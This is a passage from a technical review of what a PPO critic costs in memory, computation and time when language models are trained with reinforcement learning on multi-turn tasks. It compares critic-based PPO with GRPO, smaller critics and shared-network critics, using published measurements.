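These are real drawbacks, although identical rewards should be less common when the reward counts checks than when it marks only success or failure. PPO also began with a critic that had already trained for a whole run. Twenty steps is a short trial, given that PPO itself made almost no progress on the benchmark between steps 10 and 60. More than half of the gain that PPO made after step 10 came after step 60.

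## What PPO with a critic costs in memory, computation and time

T1's critic had 122 billion parameters, as many as its policy. To judge such a critic fairly, we need to compare the memory, computation and time it uses with those used by the rest of multi-turn training, including sandboxes, simulated users and failed runs.

### Memory

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. With the widely used Adam optimizer, each parameter takes about 18 bytes: 6 for the weight and its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of its gradients. Yang and colleagues use these figures for T1. A frozen network needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each in 16-bit precision. If every network has 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

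| Network | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 144 GB | 144 GB |
| Critic | 144 GB | none |
| Reward model, frozen | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reference model, frozen | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | 320 GB | 176 GB |

The critic is one of four networks but takes 45% of this memory. If a program supplies the reward and there is no KL penalty, the frozen reward and reference models are not needed, and adding the critic doubles the total memory, as Hou and colleagues point out.

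The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores for the backward pass. Their memory use grows with the number of tokens processed at once. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) compared ordinary PPO with a run that used the critic's predictions but no longer trained it. Peak memory was 9.4 GB per GPU lower in the second run, and activations accounted for about 2.4 GB of that difference.

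### Fitting a 122-billion-parameter critic

Because T1's policy and critic take turns on the same chips, the critic adds training time instead of chips, but each network has to fit on them by itself. The first joint update ran out of memory during the critic's forward pass, even though steps that trained only the critic had worked. Yang and colleagues then derived a formula for the memory each chip needs:

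m = 6(E/x + D)/s + 12E/G + 12D/(s·d) + aT/k + 4WT/k + m₀

E is the number of parameters in the experts (116 billion) and D the number in the rest of the network (about 6 billion). G is the number of chips. The layers are split into s consecutive stages on different chips, the experts in each stage are split x ways, and d groups of chips process different trajectories. The longest sequence has T tokens and is cut into k segments. W is the vocabulary size, a is a measured constant for activations, and m₀ is a small remainder. The term with W applies only to chips that hold the last stage.

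The second term, the experts' optimizer memory, depends on nothing but the number of chips. Each chip holds E/(s·x) expert parameters, and G/(s·x) chips hold the same ones and share the optimizer memory for them. Splitting the experts further gives each chip fewer parameters but leaves fewer chips to share the optimizer memory, and the two effects cancel:

12 · E/(s·x) ÷ G/(s·x) = 12E/G

This comes to about 22 GB per chip with 64 chips and about 11 GB with 128, however the experts are arranged. Reducing the split only increases the memory used by the weights and gradients, so the team kept the split at its maximum.

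Sequence length matters most in the term with W, which covers the policy's scores for every token in its vocabulary at every position. The critic needs much less memory for its output because it produces only one number per token. When sequences of 84,000 tokens are split in two, the policy's scores take about 42 GB of the roughly 102 GB on a chip. Splitting the sequences into four parts reduces this to about 21 GB, but if the number of chips is fixed, using more chips per sequence leaves fewer groups to work in parallel. With two groups, each processes 256 of the batch's 512 trajectories one after another.

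### Operations per token

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. A network with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token to run and about 6N to train with one forward and one backward pass.

Without a critic, classic RLHF uses 2N for generation, 2N for the reference model, 2N for the reward model and 6N for training the policy, or 12N in total. The critic adds 2N for its predictions and 6N for its training, which raises the total by two thirds to 20N, 40% of it from the critic.

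These figures depend on the training recipe. When a program supplies the reward and there is no reference model, adding a critic raises the total compute from 8N to 16N. If the critic trains only once on each batch, its prediction pass can also serve as the forward pass for training, which reduces the critic's share to 6N. Wei and colleagues count it this way. SAO trains the critic twice per batch, which takes up to 14N, though freezing the attention layers reduces this.

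In a mixture-of-experts model, computation depends on the parameters active for each token, while memory depends on all of them. T1's critic needs as much memory as a 122-billion-parameter network but only about as much computation as one with 10 billion. This is why Yang and colleagues found that memory, not computation, was the limit.

### Why operation counts overstate the critic's share of time

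Generation takes only 2N operations per token but uses the hardware poorly, because the policy must finish one token before starting the next and each step reads all of the active weights from memory. Suppose a chip can read 3 terabytes and perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reading the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. If the chip generated only one conversation at a time, it would spend 99.7% of its time waiting for memory.

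Generating hundreds of conversations together lets the chip read the weights once per generation step for all of them, but it must also read each conversation's own cache of earlier text. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed. The critic doesn't have this problem because it receives finished text and can process all the tokens at once. This difference is central to the analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

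Generation therefore often takes most of the elapsed time. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that it takes more than 68.4% of an RLHF iteration, and *SortedRL* reports that it uses 70% of computing resources for responses of up to 16,000 tokens. *HybridFlow* (2024) found a share of up to 81.2% in the training system NeMo-Aligner, which did not cache earlier text during generation, so the figure is a poor guide to modern software.

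If generation takes 70% of the time and the other steps divide the rest in proportion to their operations, the critic takes about 13%. Direct measurements give it more:

- In *Unlocking the Critic*, a PPO step took 582 seconds, of which critic training took 151 and policy training 160. Without critic training, the step took 421 seconds.
- *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which combines PPO with a tree search, spent 43.7% of its time on generation, 34.0% on the critic and 16.5% on policy training, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model.
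- Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, found that a separate critic took about a quarter of each PPO iteration on household tasks.

A quarter to a third is therefore a realistic estimate for small models with efficient generation, and the share should be lower where generation is slower. Even for training, operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. In the tree-search experiment, updating the critic took 63% longer than updating the policy.

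A team whose PPO runs are slow may gain more from better software than from dropping the critic. *HybridFlow* reports that its system ran PPO on average 3.7, 3.3 and 12.5 times as fast as three earlier systems, largely because it distributed the networks differently at each stage.

The division of chips matters too. T1 generates text on one set of chips and trains on another, at the same time. If n of the G chips generate, the time per step is

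max[ R/n , C/(G − n) ]

where R and C are the total chip time needed for generation and for training. The best split makes the two equal, for a step time of (R + C)/G. In an earlier configuration, Yang and colleagues increased the number of copies of the model generating text from one to three, without adding hardware, and cut the step from about 60 minutes to 23.

In the final configuration, about half of the chips generated for 16 minutes while the rest trained for 41. By the formula, moving chips from generation to training could have shortened the step to about 28 minutes, if memory allowed. The team kept the spare generation capacity to handle slow trajectories. They also report a total step time of about 57 minutes, the sum of the two times, so generation and training may not have overlapped as well as they intended.

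### Many turns

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each, including the replies from the user or tool. If the training code treats it as one sequence, each network processes 10,000 tokens. If it treats every turn as a separate sample with all the earlier text in front, the total is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000

The second arrangement is common when a chat template deletes old reasoning, because the text before a later turn then no longer simply continues the text before an earlier one. The repetition grows with the square of the number of turns. At 40 turns, the first arrangement totals 20,000 tokens and the second 410,000.

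Generation can largely avoid reprocessing repeated prefixes by reusing its cache, but ordinary training code processes them again for both the policy and the critic. If generation took 70% of the time with single sequences and the other steps slowed in proportion to their tokens, generation would take only 18% with repeated prefixes, and the critic would take a much larger share of the total. Keeping the exact tokens and joining the turns into one sequence, as T1 does to make its importance ratios more accurate, also avoids this repeated work.

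Tool output still takes computation when it is masked from the loss. The policy and the critic both have to process it, and the backward pass runs through it because later tokens depend on it.

The estimate of 2N operations also leaves out attention, in which each token draws on all earlier ones. For a typical 8-billion-parameter network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention adds about 16% to the computation in a forward pass over 10,000 tokens. Over 65,536 tokens, the context limit in Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, it would slightly more than double the computation. A critic with the same design repeats this extra computation. Models that replace some attention layers with recurrent ones, such as T1's, avoid part of it.

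### Waiting for slow trajectories

GRPO also loses time waiting for the slowest trajectory in each group. If 5% of trajectories are very slow, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one.

Bai and colleagues timed 500 training steps on eight GPUs, with 128 trajectories per step and generation running alongside training. GRPO used groups of eight trajectories, the simplified SAO used one trajectory per prompt, and their full method, Li²SAO, switched from groups to single trajectories partway through training.

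| Method | GPUs for training + generation | Mathematics | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 + 4 | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO | 2 + 6 | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
| Simplified SAO | 4 + 4 | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |
| Li²SAO | 4 + 4 | 28.9 hours | 33.1 hours |

The simplified SAO took 10% to 13% less time than the faster GRPO runs, even though it trained a critic. Bai and colleagues conclude that waiting for groups took more time than training the critic.

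That is plausible but not certain, because the hardware can work on other prompts while one group waits. On mathematics, GRPO's responses also became the longest, which would slow it down too. On Python, response lengths were more similar, and the saving was about 10%. A method with one trajectory per prompt and no critic, such as the one Hu and colleagues tested, would not have to wait for a group or train a critic, but its baseline would be cruder.

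### Sandboxes and simulated users

Training agents also takes sandbox time. In Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, each turn took about 2.6 seconds of sandbox time, or roughly 73 seconds for a 28-turn trajectory. Over 200 updates, that is about 520 sandbox-hours with 128 trajectories per update and 2,100 with 512. T1's tasks were much heavier, and a single batch used hundreds of sandbox-hours.

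In dialogue, the simulated user can require more computation than the critic. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 70-billion-parameter user. Even with a perfect cache, that user needs about 140 billion operations per token of conversation, while an 8-billion-parameter critic would add 64 billion. A 70-billion-parameter judge that reads the finished conversation adds another 140 billion per token. If a critic reduces the number of conversations needed, it reduces all of this computation.

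### Paying for a critic or for more trajectories

PPO with a critic and one trajectory per prompt takes less compute than GRPO on the same number of prompts. PPO takes 20N operations per token of trajectory length, while GRPO takes 24N with two trajectories per prompt and 96N with eight. If the total number of trajectories is the same, GRPO takes less compute, at 12N operations per token rather than 20N, but it covers fewer prompts.

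What matters is how many trajectories each method needs for an equally good update. When batches are well below the noise scale, that number is roughly proportional to ν/c², where ν is the noise scale and c the directional accuracy. Let A be the cost of a trajectory without a critic, including generation, policy training, sandboxes and simulated users, and let K be what the critic adds. Leaving out pretraining, the critic is worth its cost if

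trajectories needed without it ÷ trajectories needed with it > 1 + K/A

The right-hand side is 1.67 for classic RLHF by operation count, and it is lower for long agent tasks. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs. If policy training took most of the rest, a critic that takes about as much GPU time as policy training would raise the total by about 20%. Sandboxes and simulated users make A even larger. This fits their finding that PPO needed less compute to reach a given score at small batch sizes, but GRPO needed less at the largest, where both methods did equally well.

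Critic pretraining adds a fixed overhead, which matters most for a team that trains only one policy. Wei and colleagues used 16,000 pretraining trajectories, each of which needed a sandbox as well as GPU time.

### Failed runs and tuning

Published costs usually describe the run that worked. If a full run costs R, fails with probability q, and on average has used a fraction f of its budget when it fails, the expected cost of one success is

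R · [ 1 + f · q/(1 − q) ]

If a third of the runs collapse halfway through, the expected cost is 1.25R. A critic that raised the cost of a run by 20% but prevented these collapses would save a little money. A critic that caused collapses would add both its own cost and the cost of the failed runs. In the experiments described earlier, some PPO runs outlasted GRPO and others collapsed first, so no single value of q fits either method.

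Hardware can also fail during a run. If each step takes about an hour and a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each hour, the chance of at least one fault during T1's 110 steps is 67%. Yang and colleagues saved the weights every ten steps but not the optimizer state, so after a crash they had to restart and could not continue the run exactly.

A critic adds settings to tune. Wei and colleagues tried two learning rates for theirs and one or two passes over each batch. Testing all four combinations for a fifth of a full run each would take 0.8 of a full run's compute. All of their language-model experiments together took about 21,000 GPU-hours, including tuning, while the terminal run that used the least compute took 91. Most of the difference comes from the many comparisons they set out to make, but the compute used by one successful run is still a poor guide to how much a research project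 will need.

### Smaller critics

The most direct way to save memory and computation is to make the critic smaller than the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved a policy with 8 billion, though by less than a full-size critic did. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters could not reliably guide a policy with 14 billion, but one with 4 billion could.

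They then averaged the predictions of two small critics. Averaging helps only if the critics make different mistakes. If their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r, the error of the average has variance

σ²(1 + r)/2

Two critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data make nearly the same errors, so the correlation r between their errors is close to 1 and the second critic adds little. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy.

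In theory, replacing a 14-billion-parameter critic with these two cuts the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer states by 38%, from 504 GB to 313 GB. The measured savings were about 20% of peak memory and 20 seconds per step. The measured memory saving is probably smaller because peak memory also includes activations and other uses.

The full method also scored about 3 points higher than ordinary PPO on the 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller critics may not account for all of that gain, because the method also changes the entropy bonus and skips policy updates where the critics agree most closely. Larger critics still gave better results, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the largest that fit in memory.

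This approach divides the responses to each prompt among the critics, so every prompt needs several responses, and 32 worked well. That is a drawback for long interactions, because a team training agents would have to generate groups of trajectories as well as train critics. All the tests were single-turn, so the size a critic needs for a long conversation is still unknown.

### One network for both jobs

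SAPO, a method from Liang and colleagues, removes the separate critic. It reserves two entries in the policy's vocabulary that the policy never generates, and uses the scaled difference between the network's scores for them as the value prediction. The prediction just before a reply is V, the value of the situation, and the prediction just after it is Q, the value given that reply.

SAPO computes advantages from V alone, using GAE over turns. Using Q as a baseline would repeat the flaw in SAO's turn-level variants, so SAPO uses Q only as an extra training task. Q is trained to predict the reward plus the next turn's Q, which also improves V because the two share part of the network.

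Compared with PPO with a separate critic, SAPO lowered peak memory by 15.2% to 35.6% and the time per iteration by about 23%. The largest memory saving was on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 139.1 GB to 89.6 GB. The critic's weights, gradients and optimizer account for about 27 GB of that, so activations and buffers must make up much of the rest. Success rates, averaged over three seeds, stayed about the same:

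| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, separate critic | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| WebShop, 14B | 77.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

This comparison is the strongest evidence so far that a critic for multi-turn tasks can use far fewer computing resources, since it covers three model sizes and uses turn-level GAE for both critic-based methods. However, the tasks are fairly short, with at most 50 turns on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

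Sharing a network also creates a conflict between predicting values and writing text. The reward for success was 10, and fitting it directly would require large differences between the two scores. Liang and colleagues suspect that such differences disturb the language model, so they train on values divided by the maximum reward. Without this scaling, success on ALFWorld fell from 94.6% to 80.5% for the smallest model and from 96.1% to 85.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

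A shared network also makes several methods that have helped separate critics harder or impossible to use. The critic cannot use information hidden from the policy, such as grading tests, without an extra pass. Giving the critic its own learning rate or extra updates is also harder. T1 discarded a failed policy and kept the critic, which is impossible when the two share a network.

### Avoiding or reusing pretraining

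Li²SAO keeps a separate critic but skips its pretraining. Bai and colleagues instead train the critic during the opening phase, while the policy trains on GRPO's advantages, using the same groups of eight responses. The critic's target is each reward minus the group's average, which cannot be predicted from the prompt's difficulty alone. The critic trains only on text after successful and failed responses diverge, and a second loss trains it to score successes above failures.

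Training switches to one response per prompt once the critic has, for ten steps in a row, explained more than 20% of the variance in these adjusted rewards and ranked more than 65% of pairs correctly. The switch can happen no earlier than step 60 and no later than step 150. It happened at step 142 on mathematics and step 137 with Python.

After 500 steps, Li²SAO's average accuracy was 67.0% on mathematics, compared with 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for the simplified SAO. With Python, the three scored 64.6%, 61.8% and 63.2% respectively. Li²SAO was also the fastest, partly because it used groups early, when responses were still short. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model family, and Bai and colleagues could not compare Li²SAO with the original SAO because the original's pretrained critic is not public.

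A team that already has a good critic can stop training it, which shortened each step by 28% in *Unlocking the Critic*. Producing that critic took 901 GPU-hours of PPO. Each step was 161 seconds shorter, and the reported throughput implies eight GPUs, so it would take about 2,500 steps to save that many GPU-hours. Those hours also produced the policy from which the later runs started, so only part of them should be counted toward the critic.
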